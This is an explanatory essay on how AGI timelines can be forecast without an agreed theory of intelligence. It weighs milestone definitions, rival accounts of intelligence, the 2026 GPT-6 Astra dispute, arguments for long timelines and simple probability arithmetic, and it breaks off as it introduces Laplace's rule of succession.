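# Inferring AGI timelines from expert opinion without an agreed theory of intelligence

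## What an AGI timeline is and what a theory of intelligence would add

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such a system will arrive. Governments use timelines to plan policy, investors use them to allocate money, and AI laboratories use them to set research agendas. Published timelines differ by decades, partly because forecasters use "AGI" for several different events and partly because researchers have no accepted theory of intelligence. Such a theory would explain what general intelligence consists of, precisely enough to show what a machine still lacks and how hard that would be to supply. Without one, forecasters rely on expert judgement, trends and comparisons with other technologies.

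### A timeline is a probability distribution

An AGI timeline gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each future date. People usually shorten it to the median year, by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived.

That shorthand leaves out a lot. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both have a median of 2045. Anna thinks engineers understand the remaining work fairly well, and she puts 10% on arrival by 2040 and 90% by 2050. Ben thinks that either today's methods are nearly enough or they lack something nobody has found yet. He puts 25% on arrival by 2030, 50% by 2045 and only 70% by 2100, with the rest on later dates or never. A newspaper would report that they agree, but a ministry deciding whether it needs an emergency plan by 2030 would hear "almost certainly not" from Anna and "one chance in four" from Ben. If AGI has not arrived by 2060,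 Anna will have been badly wrong, whereas Ben gave that outcome at least a 30% chance.

Survey designers ask for more than one number. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half the researchers asked about human-level AI named the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves, but the figure people quote from the result is a single year.

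### Several events share the name

The wordings in the table below recur in the forecasting literature. AI Impacts wrote the first two. The third comes from the Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The last two follow Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American policy institute RAND. (Language models drafted most of that review and the human researchers checked and revised it, so it is best read as a guide to other people's work.)

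| Term | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | For any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work |
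| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | A system matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Transformative AI | AI causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger |

Small changes in how a milestone is defined can change its forecast date. If machines must be able to do "every task", a single task they can't do postpones the milestone. If they only need to do "most" tasks, a forecaster can ignore that one, but someone must decide which tasks count and how many make a majority. AI Impacts excluded tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) seem similar, yet the survey's median years for them were 2047 and 2116.

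Surveys also define the same label differently. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in the 2010s, they counted a machine as HLMI if it could match or beat an ordinary person's performance in most occupations. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than people can. Anyone comparing two HLMI forecasts has to check which definition each survey used.

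Transformative AI, unlike the other four, is defined by its effects. Narrower systems that together sped up economic growth tenfold would qualify, even if none of them was general. A highly capable system would not qualify if its developer kept it locked in a laboratory.

Sarma and colleagues sort these targets into three stages. In the first, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. In the second, deployment, firms build the capability into products and routines that many people use. In the third, productivity, employment or the balance of power between states measurably changes. The gaps between stages vary widely. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable system might also shorten the gaps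 by helping with its own rollout.

Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the third. Sarma and colleagues point out in their review that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Different definitions do not explain all the disagreement, however, because the review also found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

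### What a theory would supply

Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse a century ahead to within minutes because they know the laws that govern the Moon and the Earth and have measured where both are now. They calculate the date from these laws and measurements, so the prediction doesn't rely on a survey of expert opinion.

A contractor building a bridge has no laws of that kind, but she has a list of the parts to build (foundations, piers, deck and cables) and records of how long each took on earlier bridges. Large projects overrun, sometimes badly, but the uncertainty is about how long each step will take. Everyone on the site agrees on what remains to be done and will recognise a finished bridge.

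An AGI forecaster has neither established laws of intelligence nor an agreed list of problems left to solve. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has named continuous learning from new experience, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The list is sensible, but nobody can show that it is complete, and nobody knows whether an item on it will take six months or twenty years. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or sooner, and in a later interview he said two to three years. New evidence may well justify the change, but without a theory, an outsider cannot work out how large a change it justifies.

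Decision analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. People who disagree about AGI often disagree about what the model should contain. The bridge contractor's uncertainty is ordinary because she and her critics share a model and argue about its numbers.

### Rival accounts of intelligence

Researchers do have theories of intelligence in a looser sense. Four of them matter for timelines, and a forecaster would track something different under each.

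The psychometric account starts from human testing. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results, to split general intelligence into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception. They adapted human tests for machines and set the target at the level of a well-educated adult. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe weakness in long-term memory.

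Of the four accounts, this one comes closest to defining an endpoint, but its framework doesn't support extrapolating the scores in a straight line. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and a line through their two scores reaches 100% early in 2029. That date is unreliable because equal gains in score don't necessarily take equal effort, and the missing points are concentrated in abilities that may be easy or nearly impossible for current designs to acquire. An older worry is that psychologists validated these tests on people, in whom the abilities tend to go together. Machines can be strong in some of these abilities and weak in others, so tests that sample human intelligence well could miss whatever a machine lacks.

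Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), dropped the human comparison altogether. For them intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they wrote it as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all computable environments with bounded reward, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The definition is exact, but it cannot be used directly as a measure because no algorithm can compute $K$ in general and the weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a related practical test that scores agents across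 automatically generated interactive environments. Even if $\Upsilon$ could be measured perfectly, forecasters would still lack a target, because the formula does not identify any value of $\Upsilon$ as the human level.

François Chollet, who designs benchmarks for AI, objects to measuring skill. Enough practice data, or enough knowledge built in by the programmer, can produce high skill at any particular task, so he wants to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, builds tests on this idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced the newest test in March 2026. It puts a system into small unfamiliar game worlds without instructions and leaves it to discover both the rules and the goal. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That definition sets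 an endpoint, but no finite set of games can establish that a system has reached it, and the foundation releases a harder edition as systems master the current one.

The remaining account is that scale and training are enough, so nobody needs to understand intelligence in order to build it. When developers add computing power and data, a language model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, and new abilities have tended to appear as it falls. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a confident version of this view some months before the company's current flagship model came out, putting progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%", as quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answers that scaling laws are empirical observations, like Moore's Law, and that this trend has already begun to fade. Even if he is wrong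 about the fading, the curves only relate computing power to prediction error. No one has established what level of error corresponds to AGI, so forecasters can't use the curves to date its arrival, and nobody else can check Brockman's percentage against them.

More data alone will not settle which of the four accounts is right, because they measure different things. One system can score well on familiar professional work, badly on long-term memory and unevenly on novel games. The accounts will then give different estimates of its progress toward AGI, even if every measurement is accurate.

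### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the lack of an agreed theory of intelligence became a problem for judging whether AGI had already arrived, as well as for predicting when it would. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived.

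The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference on AGI, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Huang had declared AGI achieved months earlier, on the grounds that an AI agent could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero.

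The most striking evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reported a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can carry over from one move to the next. With a second harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Kamradt called this a step change but declined to call Astra AGI. He wrote that the game worlds have fixed rules and closed goals, and that the foundation had warned at the test's launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

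Marcus (2026) made a similar point on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He granted that the model looked like a genuine advance, but said that nobody yet knew how robust its abilities were and expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He was sharper in his reply to Huang, who he said had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus prefers a list of ten demanding tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up for a bet at the end of 2024. Success on eight would count as strong evidence of generality. He guessed that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

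Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses the sceptics of moving the goalposts. It notes that Marcus helped to develop a different definition of AGI before falling back on the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The criticism has some merit. The tasks predate Astra, so Marcus did not invent them to exclude it, but readers can fairly ask him which of his two definitions counts.

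Applying the definitions one at a time makes the dispute somewhat less heated. Astra is not HLMI, since human workers lay bricks and Astra cannot. Under the Charter's wording the answer is less clear. OpenAI reported 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows, but nobody has shown what share of economically valuable work those tests represent. On transformative AI, Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported economists' argument that expectations of explosive growth should affect real interest rates, and found that markets did not react to the announcement. That is evidence about what investors expect of the economy, but it has little bearing on what Astra can do.

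A narrower definition does not end the argument either. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, asked whether a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. His answer was "almost", because the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

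All this makes forecasts harder to grade. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. To measure calibration, someone has to decide whether each event happened. Suppose someone said in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. Huang would count AGI as having arrived by then, and Marcus would not. Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by naming the definition, the test and the judge when they make the forecast, but then they are predicting something narrower than what most people mean by AGI.

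## Does the lack of a theory justify long timelines?

Some people find the lack of a theory reassuring because they think nobody is about to build an intelligent machine if nobody can say what intelligence consists of. One commenter on an internet forum put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at "much less than" 0.01%. Yet when a poll asked for a median year, the same commenter had no idea how to choose one, and illustrated this by generating random numbers between 1 and 275. The first put AGI in 2158 and the second in 2083, and the commenter saw no reason to prefer either.

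The comment combines two conclusions, that the date of AGI is unpredictable and that AGI is almost certainly not coming soon. People often add a third, that AGI is decades away. All three start from the premise that nobody has a theory of intelligence, but each needs a different additional premise.

| Argument | Added premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Far off | Nobody can build AGI without a theory, and finding one will take decades | AGI is decades away |
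| Unpredictable | Only someone who knows what is missing, and how hard it is to supply, can estimate the date | Nobody can estimate the date |
| Almost certainly not soon | AGI needs discoveries that today's methods lack, and they will almost certainly not all arrive within ten years | AGI within ten years has almost no probability |

Calling AGI both "far off" and "unpredictable" is inconsistent, because anyone who says that finding the theory will take decades has estimated a date. The commenter's own views are consistent, since they compared the future to thick fog, in which a person can see a short way ahead but nothing beyond.

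But to predict even ten years ahead, the commenter has to know that no route to AGI is shorter than that. They were certain that human-like intelligence is not today's neural networks scaled up a thousandfold, and that the right theory is much more complicated. These claims about what intelligence is amount to a partial theory, and the 0.01% is based on them, not on the lack of a theory.

The commenter cited the physicist David Deutsch to support the claim that the date is unpredictable. Deutsch argues that nobody can predict the content of future scientific knowledge, because predicting it would mean already having it. That is persuasive about content, but timing is a separate question. The physicists who built the Large Hadron Collider did not know the mass of the Higgs particle, yet they had good reason to expect an answer within some years of switching the machine on. Admittedly, they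 had a theory they could use to decide where to look. AGI forecasters lack an agreed theory of intelligence, which makes the date very uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't by itself justify some people's conclusion that nobody should give a probability at all.

### Why the mistakes might run in one direction

The lack of a theory of intelligence is not by itself a reason to expect AGI late rather than early. A defender of long timelines has to show that people who misjudge how hard intelligence is to build usually underestimate the difficulty, and the history of AI offers some evidence that they do.

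In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) attributed the field's cycles of enthusiasm and disappointment to a limited understanding of intelligence. In the 1980s, for example, companies built "expert systems" by having specialists write down the rules they worked by. The programs failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had also relied on common sense without noticing, so they never wrote it down. The neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on fairly simple examples but could not scale to complex problems.

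Mitchell's explanation is that people do some of the hardest parts of thinking unconsciously. Walking along a crowded pavement feels easier than playing chess, but programmers automated chess first. She quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky: "we're least aware of what our minds do best." If that is right, researchers who list the problems left to solve will tend to omit the ones that people solve without effort.

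She also thinks that researchers overrate their progress. They name a test "reading comprehension", and when a program outscores humans on it, people conclude that the program comprehends what it reads, although it may have learned statistical shortcuts that work only on that test. Researchers also treat any advance as a step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

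Mitchell wrote in mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and some of her examples are now out of date. She wrote that deep-learning systems often could not learn the abstract concepts they would need to handle new situations. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical human tester. She could reply that the test, ARC-AGI-3, is another with a name that overstates what it measures. Still, anyone who had assumed that the limits of AI systems in 2021 were fixed would have been badly wrong about the systems of 2026.

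People have overestimated the difficulty of some tasks too. Many once expected that a program would need something close to general intelligence to beat the world chess champion, but Deep Blue did it in 1997 with methods that were little use for anything else. Mitchell herself lists Go and translation among the tasks that proved relatively easy for machines. Unexpected shortcuts make parts of the remaining work shorter than they look, which offsets some of the delay from the hidden difficulties she describes. Her history of the field's repeated failures to meet its pioneers' forecasts gives some reason to think the difficulties have had the larger effect so far, but it doesn't show how the two will balance for the problems that remain.

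### Ideas that arrive on no schedule

The other half of the case for long timelines is that nobody can order a scientific insight for delivery in 2030. That is true, but it doesn't imply a long wait. Suppose AGI needs one missing idea, and researchers have a 5% chance of finding it in any given year. The chance that they find it within ten years is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

The expected wait stays at twenty years for as long as the search goes on. A forecaster would be right to estimate about twenty more years even in the year before the discovery.

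Now suppose that AGI needs three such ideas, one after another, with at most one arriving in a year. The chance of finding all three within ten years is about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the chance depends on the number of missing ideas, which we could learn from a theory of intelligence.

It is also hard to tell whether an idea is missing, because a good one can take decades to succeed. Deep neural networks have existed since the 1970s, as Mitchell notes, but succeeded on a large scale only once researchers had huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Somebody may already have published whatever AGI still needs, or it may need something no one has thought of.

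### What researchers think is missing

AI researchers have given an opinion on whether new ideas are needed for AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 of them for a 2025 report on the future of the field. TechSpot reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report's panel of 24 experienced researchers found that current systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a human-like memory for past events. The panel also pointed to gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

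The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents. They could choose which themes to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI, the study of agents with physical bodies. AAAI (2025) warned that this group was self-selected. If the AGI questions worked the same way, the 76% describes the people who cared enough about AGI to answer.

Even at face value, the figure is weak evidence about dates. Researchers were judging whether scaling would be enough, and a person can answer "very unlikely" while expecting the missing idea next year. It also isn't obvious what counts as a new idea. Developers now train language models to reason at length before answering, and researchers could disagree about whether that continues the current approach or departs from it. The survey does support the claim that most respondents thought something was missing in early 2025.

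One forum commenter observed that Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Jeff Hawkins each have a confident plan for reaching AGI, and that the four plans rest on entirely different ideas. This is good evidence that the field has not converged on a theory of intelligence, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because only one of the plans has to work.

Embodiment is a useful example because Mitchell also thinks AI researchers have neglected the body. The AAAI chapter on embodied AI presents intelligence as emerging when a body interacts with a real environment. If AGI depends on that, developers may need a lot of slow experience with robots, and timelines should lengthen. But the chapter also says that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks, and that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level embodied agents. So a person can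 believe current systems lack something essential without thinking it will be hard to add.

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, went much further than the survey and put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below 0.1%. Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, that current systems learn extremely slowly, and that scaling them up will not help. This is better than an appeal to ignorance because Bouchard identifies the missing ability, and other people can test whether machines are acquiring it. But even if scaling won't fix slow learning, something else might by 2032, and an estimate below 0.1% requires being almost certain that nothing will.

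### An attempt to prove that learning cannot get there

A mathematical proof could close that gap, and *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to provide one. It concludes that any AI system built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to produce human-like AI by training on examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation $s$ with something a person did in it. She has perfect data and any learning method, present or future. Her target is also very low. For each situation, $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a human might display, out of a larger set $B$ of possible behaviours. She needs a program $A$, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, for which

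$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the score she would get by guessing. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might do either of two in a situation, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The term $\epsilon(n)$ is the small margin by which she has to beat guessing, and $n$ measures how complicated the situations are. She doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible.

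The proof works by contradiction. Computer scientists have studied a puzzle in which someone receives a stream of data and a promise that either a small, efficient program predicts the data perfectly or no small program predicts it noticeably better than chance. Telling the two cases apart is intractable, meaning that the work required grows unmanageably fast as the problem gets bigger. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the puzzle's data and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve the puzzle efficiently, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she cannot have such a method.

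The proof's weak point is what it counts as data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that the puzzle allows any data, while Dr Ingenia only has to learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, has to follow the rules of chess. A method could work well on such data but fail on the arbitrary data in the puzzle. It would then not help solve the puzzle, and the contradiction would disappear. The proof establishes only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known for decades.

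Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics of the proof stays the same if you replace "AGI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but researchers trained a network to do it well in 2012.

This objection seems to refute the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy says that he has not proved the opposite, and that a good way of training AGI may not exist. Van Rooij and colleagues' more modest claim, that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, is better supported. Their theorem is also difficult to use for timelines because it is about whether a machine can reproduce human behaviour, while AGI only requires a machine to match people's results. For example, a chess program can beat every human player without choosing the moves that a human would.

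If the proof had worked, it would have justified very long timelines for AI that learns from data. The justification would have been a fact about intelligence and learning, rather than the lack of a theory.

### Building something before understanding it

Natural selection produced human brains without a theory of intelligence, by keeping what worked. This is a counterexample to the "far off" argument's assumption that people need such a theory before they can build an intelligent machine.

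Evolution produced general intelligence without a theory, but that doesn't show it can be done quickly. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to people, and tested an enormous number of animals. We also can't tell from the human case how lucky the process was, because any creature able to ask the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, however rare such planets are. But engineers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can choose a goal, copy a good design exactly and train a system on the writings of people who are already intelligent.

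Human inventors have also worked ahead of theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of a mine in 1712, but physicists did not work out the laws of thermodynamics until the mid-1800s. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, decades before scientists established that germs cause disease. In many other cases, theory came first. Einstein described the physical process behind the laser in 1917, and nobody built one until 1960. It is also hard to imagine anyone inventing a nuclear reactor by trial and error.

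Inventors can do without a theory when trials take little time or money and success is easy to recognise. Newcomen could see whether his engine raised water, then change a valve and try again. AI developers can similarly measure a language model's error in predicting text at every step of training, but rival accounts of intelligence differ on whether reducing that error eventually produces general intelligence.

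Mitchell's paper quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who in 1977 likened AI researchers to medieval alchemists, mixing substances to see what happened without a satisfactory theory. Winograd meant this partly as encouragement, because the alchemists' experience gave later chemists their data. But the alchemists also spent centuries trying to make gold from other metals, which no chemical reaction can do, and they had no way of finding that out. People who work without a theory may be one adjustment away from success or may be using methods that can never succeed, and their daily work can look much the same in either case. This supports the view that the arrival of AGI is hard to predict, but not the view that it is far off.

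### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned of the dangers of AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. In a 2017 essay, he argued that the lack of a theory undermines confident long timelines. To know that AGI is decades away, he said, you would have to know which insights are missing and how hard they are to find, and people are unlikely to know that until they have found them all.

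The fire alarm in Yudkowsky's title comes from a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. People would always be able to dispute the signs, and most experts would feel much as they had decades earlier until very near the end.

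He supported this with two cases. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised the first one.

The Wright story appears to be true. Wilbur told it himself in a speech in France in 1908, to show that he was no prophet. He had made the remark after a discouraging season of glider trials, in which the wings produced much less lift than the brothers had expected from published figures. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves.

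The Fermi case is weaker. It comes from another physicist, Leo Szilard, who recalled a conversation in early 1939, nearly four years before the first reactor ran. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Things with a 10% chance do happen, so the outcome doesn't show that Fermi judged badly. He also changed his mind quickly. Within a couple of months, experiments at Columbia University, some his own, had shown that splitting uranium releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi was still talking of fifty years in 1940, but admits he no longer has the source.

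Wright and Fermi also both knew which quantity mattered, lift for Wright and neutrons for Fermi, and a measurement changed their minds. AGI researchers have no agreed quantity to measure, so the two cases are imperfect guides to AGI. If anything, this difference strengthens Yudkowsky's argument, because AGI researchers could get even less warning.

The cases are clearly cherry-picked if they are taken as evidence of how often experts are surprised. Suppose the leaders of a field say every year that success is at least twenty years away, and it comes after sixty years. Forty of their statements will have been right, but people will remember the ones from the last year or two. Someone who wanted the opposite lesson could cite the physicist Homi Bhabha, who predicted in 1955 that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, though power companies still can't generate electricity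 with it.

Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He granted that people were already saying "fifty years" sixty years before he wrote, so the phrase is not a certain sign that a breakthrough is close. His argument needs only one good case, such as the Wright case, to show that a leading expert can feel decades away from success when it is close. To learn how often this happens, somebody would have to collect a field's forecasts before knowing how they turned out.

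His most telling evidence concerns AI itself. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80% or more on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Within months, a new method had raised the best score on that test from between 50% and 60% to as much as 70%, which was still below 80% but much closer to it.

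This is only an anecdote, told by someone with a side in the argument. But it is fair to expect anyone who is sure about the next ten years to have some confident predictions about the next two. Yudkowsky applied the same standard to people who think AGI is near, and said that most of them had no model of progress either.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. His Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* replied to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology and that society should press ahead with AI. Alexander says people had been making the same mistake about timelines for years, reasoning that because nobody has any idea when AGI will arrive, it will not arrive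 soon.

He looked for a stronger underlying argument and found three candidates. The first relies on base rates, but people can choose whichever past cases suit them. The second is that when there are a great many possibilities, any one of them is unlikely. Applied to timelines, this means that AGI could arrive in any of hundreds of years, and the next ten are only a few of them. That is true, but it doesn't make the probability tiny. If the forum commenter's random draw between 1 and 275 were a real forecast, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 would be ten in 275, or 3.6%, which is more than 350 times the commenter's own upper limit of 0.01%. The commenter offered the draw to show that nobody has a better method, not as a forecast, but someone who was truly that ignorant still could not arrive at a probability anywhere near that limit.

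The last rule Alexander considers is that anything without proof has no chance of being true. He compares it to doctors' claims early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was "no evidence" the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet done the studies. A lack of evidence that AGI is near would count against short timelines only if such evidence should have appeared by now.

His own rule for total ignorance also has problems. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it a 50% chance. But if AGI by 2030 and AGI by 2035 both have a 50% chance, there is no chance that AGI arrives in the five years between them, which is absurd. Applying the rule to only one date avoids this, but then the forecast depends on which date you ask about first.

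For the same reason, ignorance can't support short timelines. The fact that nobody knows what is missing is no more a reason to expect AGI early than to expect it late. Alexander argued that when you have no idea when something will happen, the answer is sometimes "soon", but this doesn't establish how likely an early date is. His example was GPT-4, which he said "sort of qualifies" as AGI, though this takes a much looser definition than most forecasters use.

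Ignorance spreads a forecast out. If someone who thinks AGI will most likely arrive around 2060 realises that they understand the problem less well than they thought, they should raise their probability for both the 2030s and the 2100s, and perhaps for never. Their median might not move, but their forecast would be more like Ben's in the earlier example and less like Anna's.

### How sure a forecaster would have to be

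Some simple arithmetic shows how much confidence a near-zero forecast requires. Suppose that if AGI requires a theory of intelligence, it has no chance of arriving within ten years. This is generous to the sceptic, since someone might find the theory next year. Suppose also that if AGI does not require a theory, it has a 40% chance. Both numbers are illustrative. If $r$ is the probability that AGI requires a theory, then

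$$P(\text{AGI within ten years}) = r \times 0 + (1 - r) \times 0.4.$$

For the total to be less than 0.01%, $1 - r$ has to be less than 0.025%, so the forecaster must be more than 99.975% sure that AGI requires a theory. A forecaster who is 90% sure gets a 4% chance of AGI within ten years, and one who is 99% sure gets 0.4%.

A sceptic can dispute the 40%, but even if they replace it with 4%, they still need to be 99.75% sure that building intelligence requires a theory. It is hard to see where such confidence could come from in a field with no accepted account of intelligence.

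A different way to use the missing theory is to treat it as evidence. A forecaster starts with some probability of AGI within ten years, notices that no theory exists, and adjusts. How far to adjust depends on how surprising the lack of a theory would be if AGI were in fact close. Say it has an 80% probability if AGI will arrive within ten years, and a 95% probability if it won't. Starting from 30%, Bayes' rule gives

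$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.24}{0.905} \approx 27\%.$$

The drop is small because the lack of a theory is almost as likely if AGI is near as if it is far away. A drop from 30% to 0.01% would require the lack of a theory to be more than 4,000 times as likely if AGI is far away as if it is near.

The 80% is the estimate most open to dispute. Someone who thinks that a good theory always comes well before the machine might put it at 20%, which would lower the result to about 8%. The right estimate depends on whether AGI is more like the laser or the steam engine. The lack of a theory of intelligence is also well known, so a forecaster who starts at 30% has probably already accounted for it and should not lower the forecast again for the same reason.

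Developers have built much more capable systems since 2021 without finding a theory of intelligence, which is some evidence that they can go further without one. However, Mitchell's warning applies, because people may be mistaking better scores for progress towards generality.

To justify a near-zero probability, a sceptic has to replace "we don't know what intelligence is" with a specific claim about something AGI needs, good evidence that present methods can't supply it, and a strong reason to think nobody will find another way in time. Van Rooij and colleagues tried to provide all three with a proof, and Bouchard tried to do so with an account of learning.

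A merely long timeline needs much less justification. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that AGI needs some new idea, gives that idea a 10% chance of arriving and being put to use within ten years, and keeps the 40% chance for the case where nothing new is needed. Their probability of AGI within ten years is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4$, or 16%. They can reasonably have a median several decades away while still giving AGI about a one-in-six chance of arriving within ten years.

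## Setting a starting probability without a theory

Before a forecaster can update on evidence, they need a starting probability, which statisticians call a prior. The simplest way to get one for AGI is to ignore how AI works and count how long people have been trying to build it. Historians usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each calendar year from 1956 through 2025 counts as one attempt, researchers have failed 70 times.

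### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance $p$ of rising each day, and that before any sunrises are observed, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. We can make the same assumptions about AGI, with $p$ as the chance of building it in any one year.

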